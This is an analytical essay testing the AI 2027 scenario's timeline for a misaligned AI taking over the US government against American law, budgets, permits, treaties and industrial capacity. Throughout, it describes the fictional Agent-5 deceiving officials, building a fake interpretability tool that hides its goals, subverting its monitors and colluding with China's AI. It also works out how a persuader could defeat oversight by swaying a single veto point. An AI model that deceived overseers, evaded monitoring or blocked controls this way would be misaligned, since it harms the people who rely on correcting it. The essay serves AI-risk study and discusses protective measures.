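The best-known court case on these limits is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers planned a strike, and on 8 April 1952 President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but government lawyers argued that its procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis, so Truman relied on his general powers as President. A judge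 ruled against him on 29 April, an appeals court put the ruling on hold the next day, and the Supreme Court held by 6–3 on 2 June that the seizure was unlawful. Truman returned the mills at once.

The seizure lasted 55 days, so a persuader would have had nearly two months even though the court moved exceptionally fast. But Truman lost because he had skipped the slow procedure that Congress had provided. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against its will. An adviser who wanted a decision to survive in court would therefore look for a statute to base it on. Many more emergency statutes now exist, although Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let the act's requisition power expire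 in 1953.

Officials can also refuse to carry out an order. On 20 October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, which delayed the firing by a few hours until the next official in line carried it out. But the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. In March 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI prepared to resign over a secret surveillance programme. President Bush renewed it anyway, then agreed to change it after speaking to them.

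Refusal therefore works mainly through what other people learn from it. A persuader would have to convince the officials, or convince the President that their departure would do little damage. That would be harder to do quietly if ten of them were ready to resign together. Officials who trust the AI, as most do in *AI 2027*, have no reason to refuse.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies. They can demand documents and report what they find to Congress, but they cannot cancel a contract or an order. An investigation usually takes months. The President can remove them, but the law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them without notice. A judge ruled in September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give the notice and fire them again.

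### One refusal is enough

A persuader who wants no new oversight has an easier task than one who wants a new policy. Suppose a proposal to restrain an AI needs the agreement of ten bodies, each of which independently agrees with a probability of 0.9. The proposal passes with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A persuader could change those odds in several ways:

| What the persuader achieves | Chance that the proposal passes |
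|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| One body is certain to agree | 39% |
| All ten agree with a probability of 0.99 | 90% |
| One body is certain to refuse | 0% |

Persuading one of the ten bodies to reject a proposal defeats it, while persuading one to approve it raises the chance of approval by only four percentage points. An opponent can also choose whichever body is easiest to convince. Lobbyists already succeed more often when they oppose bills than when they support them, and a refusal requires no drafting, money or construction.

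The table assumes that the proposal gets one chance. If its supporters make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. All five still fail if the persuader's chosen body refuses every time, but if it gives way one time in ten, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. Blocking has to work for as long as anyone keeps trying, which may be years, but in *AI 2027* it has to work only until the AI no longer needs human permission.

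If one route to oversight is blocked, its supporters can try another. Congress could pass a statute, an agency could use a power it already has, or any of the 50 states could pass its own law. The persuader has to block every route. If each state independently had a 5% chance of passing a strict law in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 92%. A captured President could block most of the federal routes at once but could not veto a California law. Overriding state laws takes a federal statute, so the persuader would then need the agreement of everyone able to block that statute.

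In May 2026 the White House prepared an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government up to 90 days to test their most advanced models before release. The President held it back. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that the investor David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, was instrumental in this and dropped his opposition once the 90 days became 30. The President signed the weaker order on 2 June. Sacks had no formal veto, but the President, who could block the order, listened to him.

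The letter about Fable followed ten days later, through a department that the order had given only a consultative role. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. Conner and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call this a licensing system in all but name, although the order had ruled out creating mandatory licensing. Blocking the stronger order thus did little to keep the government out of decisions about releases, because officials worried about the models had another tool.

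A lasting power to shut down dangerous AI would be harder to obtain. In July a bipartisan group of legislators proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order such shutdowns, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Their bill must pass both chambers of Congress and get past the President, so a persuader who opposed it could choose whom to win over.

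Removing an AI can require more agreement than adopting it did. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the President's June memo on military AI bars companies from disabling models that the armed forces are using. The rule protects the military from a supplier that changes its mind. But if OpenBrain's staff found that a deployed model was misaligned, they would need the government's consent to switch it off, and the officials deciding might be taking advice from that model.

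### A government that falls behind

Delay can also weaken the people who would have to notice a problem. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that slow adoption of AI could leave the US government unable to respond to the dangers AI creates. Companies would act faster than regulators could follow, and might eventually have to regulate themselves.

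Lizka Vaintrob gives several reasons why the gap could widen. Agencies struggle to hire technical staff, their data and computer systems are old, and officials get little reward for trying something new. Organisations that use AI well also gain money and experience that help them use the next model. Even a constant delay matters more as progress speeds up. If the best AI doubles in some ability each year and the government stays one year behind, the difference grows from one unit to two, then to four.

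Waiting also makes a hurried change more likely. Vaintrob expects that agencies that put off using AI might adopt it after a crisis with little testing, at a time when models are more dangerous and fewer companies supply them. This is close to what happens in *AI 2027*, where fear of China leads officials to rely on one company's system within weeks.

Some of the evidence has changed since April 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had accelerated, but a handful of large agencies accounted for most of it. The Pentagon has more than 1.6 million users on its AI platform and is hardly a slow adopter. The agencies that would examine a dangerous model may be in a worse position. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for the new testing process, has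 lost a third of its staff.

More AI in government would not necessarily solve the problem. Officials who depend on a system may be reluctant to restrict it, and Vaintrob warns that they could unknowingly rely on AI that somebody has shaped to serve a hidden agenda. Agent-5 is such a system. Her argument supports giving overseers their own tools and expertise, preferably from more than one supplier, but not faster adoption of whatever the leading company sells.

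### When delay works against the AI

The argument about blocking assumes that an AI benefits if nothing changes. That depends on what happens by law when nobody decides. Existing rules stay in force, some budgets and powers expire, and a project without its permit cannot lawfully begin.

| If nobody agrees on anything new | Result | Effect on an AI that wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| No federal oversight statute passes | Developers face no new federal duties | Helps |
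| Nobody orders the removal of an AI already in use | It stays in use | Helps |
| Congress does not override state AI laws | They remain in force | Hinders |
| An agency does not grant a permit | Construction cannot lawfully start | Hinders |
| Congress passes no full defence budget | Stopgap funding bars new production | Hinders |
| Congress does not renew the Defense Production Act | Most of its powers lapse | Hinders building, but also removes a possible restraint |

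An AI that already has what it needs would gain from a deadlock. But one that still needs factories, electricity and exemptions would have to get decisions made, and its opponents could block a decision with a single refusal.

Federal budgets are the clearest case, because they run out unless Congress acts. A disagreement over funding closed much of the government for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. In September 2026 Congress and the President avoided another closure with a stopgap law that runs until 11 December. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Pentagon cannot use that money to start new production or to produce more than it did under the 2026 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* also lists a ban on new multiyear contracts. Congress can write exceptions into a stopgap law, but somebody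 has to get them included before it passes. Private money does not expire like this, so a company as rich as OpenBrain could keep building wherever it already had permits.

The Defense Production Act also expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. When it lapsed in October and November 2025, agencies could not issue new contracts that put them ahead of a company's other customers, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Another lapse would slow an AI that needed scarce transformers for its factories, but it could also deprive the government of a way to restrain that AI. President Trump has named the act among the existing laws that could control dangerous AI, although *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warnings that nobody has tested such tools on the most advanced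 models. Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five years and sometimes for a few months.

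## The steps of AI 2027's capture, tested one by one

In the race ending of AI 2027, people hand power to Agent-5 or its successor in eight steps. AI 2027 rarely specifies the legal form of a step, so the table gives the most likely one under American law. The other columns list separately the agreement, the fixed dates, and the work and construction that each step involves.

| Step | Likely legal instrument | Who must agree | Fixed dates | Work and construction | What persuasion alone changes |
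|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee keeps Agent-4, then gives Agent-5 more autonomy (October–November 2027) | Amended contract, company decisions | A majority of ten members | None | Safety fixes, monitoring | Nearly everything |
| President refuses a pause treaty (November 2027) | None | The President | None | None | Everything |
| Agent-5 advises Congress, cabinet and military (from December 2027) | Contracts, security approvals | Each office and its security officials | None for an existing supplier | Secure computers for classified use | Willingness to use it |
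| Public release (mid-2028) | Company decision after voluntary testing | OpenBrain and, in practice, the White House | Up to 30 days of testing | Safety case, computing capacity | Officials' consent |
| Weapons with no human in the loop (2028) | Pentagon directive, defence budget | Pentagon leaders; Congress for the money | Budget year starting 1 October | Design, testing, production | Approval |
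| Special economic zones (2028) | Act of Congress | House majority, 60 senators, the President | Permit and comment periods, unless the act removes them | Roads, power, buildings | Passage of the act |
| A million robots a month (December 2028) | Contracts and permits | Investors, factory owners, suppliers | Antitrust waiting period for large takeovers | Almost all of it | Money and priority |
| Agreement with China (2029) | Treaty or executive agreement | 67 senators, or the President alone; China | New President on 20 January | New chips, inspections | Signatures and votes |

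The first three steps need few agreements and no statutes or factories. According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, and the slow steps all come after that. Delay therefore mainly obstructs what Agent-5 does after it has probably won.

### The three steps of 2027

OpenBrain already works for the Department of Defense under an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract exempt from most procurement rules. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, officials amend this agreement to set up the Oversight Committee. Such an amendment needs only the two parties' signatures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* similarly describes the government's general approach as drawing AI companies into a relationship like a defence contractor's without fully nationalising them.

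The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, but in opposite directions, so two members' votes decide whether humanity survives. Agent-5 does not exist yet, and the scenario does not show Agent-4 lobbying anyone, so ordinary human persuasion is enough to sway the vote. OpenBrain's worried researchers argue for stopping, less worried colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and the CEO proposes a compromise that lets work continue at almost full speed.

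The grants of autonomy in November depend more on Agent-5's technical work. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading AI models' thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely shows Agent-5's own thoughts to be harmless. A waiting period would have helped only if somebody had used the time to build an independent tool.

The President can refuse the pause treaty without anyone else's consent. He could have accepted a pause just as easily, because he could quickly sign a political commitment with China and instruct OpenBrain through its contract.

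The advisory role is the most exposed to delay of the three. Agent-5 has about a month to get from OpenBrain to senior officials, some of whom use separate groups of copies on secure computers. A new version of Gemini, which the Pentagon had already approved, took about eight weeks to reach its staff. Agent-5 would have to be at least as quick, while also being cleared for classified material. It could do the security paperwork itself, but an official would still have to accept the risk.

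If that approval took until spring, Agent-5 could still advise officials on unclassified matters, and the scenario's critical month might move from December to March or April. The timetable would be wrong, but the outcome would not change unless somebody found out about Agent-5 in those months.

### The safety case

No American law currently requires companies to get approval before releasing a model. California requires developers of the largest models to publish a report on each new one, and the President's order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of voluntary testing. But the letter that shut down Fable shows that officials can still stop a release, so OpenBrain would in practice need the White House's goodwill.

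OpenBrain releases Agent-5 after a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use. The safety case shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests, and *AI 2027* states in a footnote that this is true. A government that tested for 300 days instead of 30 would presumably reach the same conclusion. The danger comes from Agent-5's own goals, which this safety case does not address.

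Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) suggests that requiring companies to publish their safety cases would raise the number of people checking their plans from tens to hundreds. Some of those readers might ask about Agent-5's goals, so publication seems more useful than giving the same few reviewers extra time.

### Weapons that need no human decision

Agent-5 alarms the American military about China's weapons, then promises to deliver weapons that can resist them within a few months. Senior officers overcome their discomfort about taking people out of the loop.

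The law would hardly slow them down. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. The department can also rewrite the directive, but it must tell Congress within 30 days. Nuclear weapons get somewhat more protection, because Congress declared in 2024 that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a President's decision to use them.

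Funding and production would take longer. Congress has to fund large new programmes, although the Pentagon can move a few billion dollars a year between accounts, often with the agreement of congressional committees. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to deploy thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. According to press reports, it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline, even though Pentagon leaders had made it a priority.

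But some of what Agent-5 offers needs no factory. *AI 2027* lists intelligence analysis, espionage and military command, where Agent-5 outperforms every American strategist in simulations. The military could adopt these as software on computers it already has. *AI 2027* also lists undersea drones to follow enemy nuclear submarines, and perhaps a few thousand drones would be enough. Agent-5 could therefore gain a great deal of military influence well before the robot factories were running.

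### Special economic zones

In AI 2027, both America and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and officials waive red tape. Alexander describes the idea as giving the superintelligences some land, even a random desert, and letting them cover it with factories free of normal regulations. He expects the work to start in existing car factories in ordinary cities, perhaps with small zones covering a few blocks of Detroit.

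The United States has no zones like this. In the foreign-trade zones that Congress authorised in 1934, companies can postpone or avoid customs duties but must still follow environmental and labour law. Without a new statute, officials would have to go through the existing laws one by one.

| Law | What it could hold up | Who could waive it for a private factory |
|---|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act | Federal permits, loans and land leases | The agency involved can shorten its review in an emergency |
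| Clean Air Act | Building a large new source of pollution; a permit decision can take a year | Nobody in general; the President can suspend some toxic-pollution limits for two years at a time |
| Clean Water Act | Filling in wetlands | The Army Corps of Engineers can speed up a permit in an emergency |
| Endangered Species Act | Federally approved projects that threaten protected species | A committee of senior officials, which must agree if the defense secretary cites national security |
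| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Dangerous workplaces | The labor secretary, for national defence, after offering a hearing |
| State and local zoning, building, fire and pollution rules | Nearly every factory | The state or local government, or Congress by overriding them |

The last row is the hardest for a captured President. He can pressure a governor but cannot cancel a state's building code, even in a national emergency. A friendly state could pass its own exemptions. Texas has plenty of empty land, but its legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years. In 2028 the governor would have to call a special session, which can last at most 30 days.

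The President could go further with factories that the government owns. Several pollution laws let him exempt federal facilities for a year at a time if he finds this to be in the country's "paramount interest". Presidents have used this power repeatedly since 1995 to keep a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, exempt from parts of the hazardous waste law. But a private factory does not qualify just because it stands on a military base, and a government factory needs money from Congress, whereas in the scenario Wall Street provides the trillions of dollars.

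A national network of private zones would therefore need an act of Congress, but the act could be short. The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets one official, the secretary of homeland security, waive "all legal requirements" that would slow the building of barriers at the border. A waiver takes effect when it is published in the Federal Register, and opponents can sue only on constitutional grounds, within 60 days. In 2008 Secretary Michael Chertoff waived more than 30 federal laws, along with related state rules, for hundreds of miles of fence.

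That act became law 105 days after it was introduced in the House. Its supporters had attached it to a bill that paid for tsunami relief and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which the Senate passed 100–0. If Congress acted as quickly on factories, starting in January 2028, the zones could legally exist by May. This is the best evidence that the scenario's timetable is possible, but meeting it would require finding a bill that Congress has to pass and overcoming opposition within a few months. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, for a Congress that sits until January 2029, so Agent-5 would probably need the leaders of both parties. In *AI 2027*, politics has by then become friendlier and less partisan.

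Waivers also do not change property rights. Some landowners' lawsuits over the border fence were still open about a decade after the government took the land. Investors in the zones would probably avoid most such disputes by buying land from willing sellers.

AI 2027 accounts for the risk of lawsuits elsewhere in the scenario. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A footnote explains that this works because the rivals' leaders agree not to sue and accept token payments. Getting five company heads to agree is much easier than getting everyone who lives near a new factory to agree. If the zones needed residents' consent, they would probably start in a few friendly places and spread over years.

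### A million robots a month

AI 2027 has American and Chinese zones making a million robots a month by December 2028. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, or about 45,000 a month. The scenario's rate is about 22 times that, although its robots are probably smaller and simpler than many of those the federation counted.

Growth inside the zones could not achieve this in time. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully autonomous robot economy would double in about a year, and going from 45,000 robots a month to a million takes four and a half doublings. Trade with the rest of the economy would speed up growth, but most of the first year's output would have to come from converting existing factories, as the scenario describes.

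American car factories may have enough capacity to convert to making robots. They make roughly 10 million cars and trucks a year, or about 850,000 a month. If a robot weighs 70 kilograms, a million of them weigh about 70,000 tonnes, less than a twentieth of the weight of one month's vehicles. Parts are a harder problem. Robots need large numbers of precise motors and gears, and many of the magnets in those motors come from China, which would have good reason to stop selling them during an arms race. In the scenario, China's AI secretly cooperates with Agent-5, so it might find ways to keep the magnets coming.

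Alexander compares the plan with Willow Run, the factory in Michigan where Ford made bombers during the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, the factory was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, and could draw on its existing staff and factories. Alexander thinks three years is perhaps the right historical comparison. The scenario assumes a superintelligence could do it in one year, and he admits he is sceptical.

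He also notes that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all the American car companies combined, excluding Tesla, and could have bought Ford "tomorrow". A buyer of a company that size normally has to wait 30 days for antitrust review, though the agencies can end the wait early, and Ford's shareholders would have to approve the sale. The Ford family's special shares carry 40% of the votes, so a persuader could start with the family. But owning Ford would not speed up making and installing new machines, which takes months.

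If conversion took three years from early 2028, the zones would reach a million robots a month in early 2031. AI 2027's own date for reaching that rate is the weakest date in the race ending, and it depends very little on how persuasive Agent-5 is.

### The agreement with China

In 2029 the two governments agree to end their arms buildup and replace both AIs with Consensus-1, which the AIs have designed together. The United States can legally make such an agreement in three ways.

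| Form | Approval needed in the United States | Example | From agreement to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators who vote | New START, limiting nuclear weapons, 2010 | 303 days |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each chamber and the President | SALT I interim agreement on missiles, 1972 | 130 days |
| Agreement or political commitment by the President | The President, within existing powers | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 186 days |

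If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. New START got 71 votes, only four more than the 67 it would have needed if everyone had voted. A persuader might win over 67 senators, but avoiding the vote would be much easier.

A 1961 law makes that harder for part of the deal. It bars the government from committing the country to reduce or limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or under a law passed by Congress. Ending the arms buildup would seem to need such approval, though a President could call the limits voluntary. OpenBrain and the government could change their contract and start replacing Agent-5 without that approval, and the replacement is the part of the deal the AIs care about most.

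The replacement would take time. In the later variant by the AI Futures Project, governments sign a treaty within weeks of a drone attack on a data centre, but making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Auditors then get devices that show whether a server is training AI, and data centres gradually come back online. Kokotajlo said the events in this variant felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" to him, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

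The Iran deal took 186 days to start even though President Obama did not need the Senate's consent. Congress had given itself time to review it, and Iran then had to remove thousands of centrifuges while inspectors checked the work. Such agreements are also fragile. President Trump withdrew from this one in 2018 without a vote. Consensus-1 would be much harder to withdraw from, since by then it would be running on most of the country's chips.

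The handover is one of the last good opportunities to discover the deception, because foreign inspectors and engineers have to examine the new system. But they would mostly check that both countries had really switched. Showing that Consensus-1 has the goals its designers claim is harder, and both governments rely on AI to do it.

### Medicines and the FDA

AI 2027 plainly acknowledges institutional delay in one place. In mid-2028 new medicines appear every week, but they move through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)" speed. This happens even though Agent-5 advises most senior officials by then and nearly everyone would presumably like the medicines sooner.

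Persuasion can shorten some of this delay. The FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, or six for a priority drug, and in 2025 it launched a programme that aims for one to two months. In an emergency it can authorise a product before full approval. But trials in patients have a minimum length. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine on 27 July 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine 137 days later. It had asked for about two months of safety data after the second dose. Officials could have dropped that condition, but they could not have learned from any argument, within two weeks, which side effects would appear after two months.

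In AI 2027, the same government waives red tape for robot factories and leaves much of it in place for cancer drugs. The difference is reasonable, since officials believe they are in an arms race and a faulty robot can go back to the factory. Slow drug approval also doesn't hinder Agent-5, because its plan doesn't depend on approved medicines. An AI can take control through the few areas where officials are in a hurry, even while institutions remain slow in most others.

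### Persuasion or trust

On LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI risk, people disagree about what Agent-5's success would require. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a debate with a friend who thought that power works somewhat like an efficient market, because others notice and resist when somebody finds a new way to gain it. The post answers that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over whole countries anyway. It adds that an AI only slightly better at persuasion could support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. The heads of AI companies would be obvious first targets, since they already tend to expect AI to turn out well.

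These examples do not fit *AI 2027*'s timetable well. The Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, passed only 52 days after he became chancellor. But he had led his party for more than a decade, and his followers used arrests and intimidation to pass it. The post's writer accepts that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, but replies that an AI can wait for one too. That may be so, but an AI that has to wait for a crisis cannot count on succeeding within three months.

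One reader of the post suggested that AI would surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution has shaped the human mind for persuading others. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weaken this objection, at least for conversations in text. Another reader asked what an AI would do with power if it still needed people to run civilisation. Someone answered that it would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots and then take over, which is roughly the plot of the race ending.

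Cody Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* puts more weight on incentives than on persuasive skill. A politician's AI has usually been right before, the politician's colleagues rely on it too, and it chooses which documents to summarise and how. Anyone who checks everything falls behind rivals who don't. *AI 2027* has the same idea in a footnote, where officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to those who accept it.

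One reader objected that "persuasion" was the wrong word for what Rushing described, a temptation to defer to a competent adviser. The reader argued that politicians already depend on technical advisers who exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and democracies have survived. Rushing replied that a human adviser rarely influences many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still do most of the important thinking themselves. The reader then accepted that the temptation to defer to AIs as capable as Agent-4 or Agent-5 would probably be strong.

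The reader seems right that trust matters more than persuasion in *AI 2027*. Alexander also wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the scenario would not change much if superhuman persuasion were impossible. This weakens objections based only on the limits of persuasion, but relying on trust creates another problem for the timetable. An adviser earns trust by being right repeatedly about things that people can check, and many political decisions take months to turn out well or badly. In December 2027 officials have known Agent-5 for a few weeks at most, so the scenario needs them to transfer to it the trust they built up with earlier OpenBrain models. People often trust a new version of a familiar product, but here the whole country has just learned from a leaked memo that the previous version might be working against its makers.

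Rushing suggests several protections that would be easier to set up before such trust exists. Governments could avoid giving all copies of an AI a large shared memory, place rival AIs where they can catch each other's lies, and let outside researchers publish cases of a model deceiving its users. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, and researchers then catch separate copies telling contradictory stories.

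### Would delay in 2028 and 2029 still matter?

People can still physically stop Agent-5 in December 2027. Agent-5 avoids an open coup because humans could probably "pull the plug" if they tried, and they still control the nuclear weapons. In August, government and OpenBrain officials had also agreed on an emergency shutdown system for suspicious data centres. The scenario dates the loss of control to December in the sense that nobody with the authority to stop Agent-5 is likely to try. Delay after that would matter if it gave somebody a reason to try.

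There is a good case that it would. Without robots, Agent-5 needs people to run power stations and repair its computers. If the zones took three years to reach full production, Americans would hold federal elections in 2028 and 2030 first. Rival AIs would also improve. In the scenario, China's DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, when it works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it. American companies a few months behind OpenBrain might reach the same level soon afterwards, and if one of them had a trustworthy AI, that AI could warn people.

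The case for entrenchment is also strong. Each quiet week makes people more confident that the AI is safe, and those who predicted disaster look more foolish. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has completely subverted the system that monitors it. It thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so every month of delay gives it almost 17 years of thinking time. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because a delay of a few years would only slightly reduce the resources it could eventually reach in space.

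A simple calculation with invented figures shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody finds convincing proof against Agent-5, and that only the first discovery counts. If the discovery comes at the start, there is a 50% chance that officials act on it. The table gives the chance that they stop Agent-5 during the delay.

| Officials' willingness to act | One year of delay | Two years of delay |
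|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50% | 23% | 35% |
| Halves every three months | 10% | 10% |

In the first case, the second year of delay is worth 12 percentage points. In the second case, that year is worth almost nothing, and more than half of the 10% comes from the first three months. *AI 2027* resembles the second case because officials come to feel that losing Agent-5 would be like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. If that is right, waiting a few months for security approval in late 2027 could do more good than years of arguments over zoning in 2029.

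Larsen, one of the scenario's co-authors, wants the delay to come even earlier. In July 2026 he and others called for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a year, giving governments more time to work out their policies before anyone built a superintelligence.
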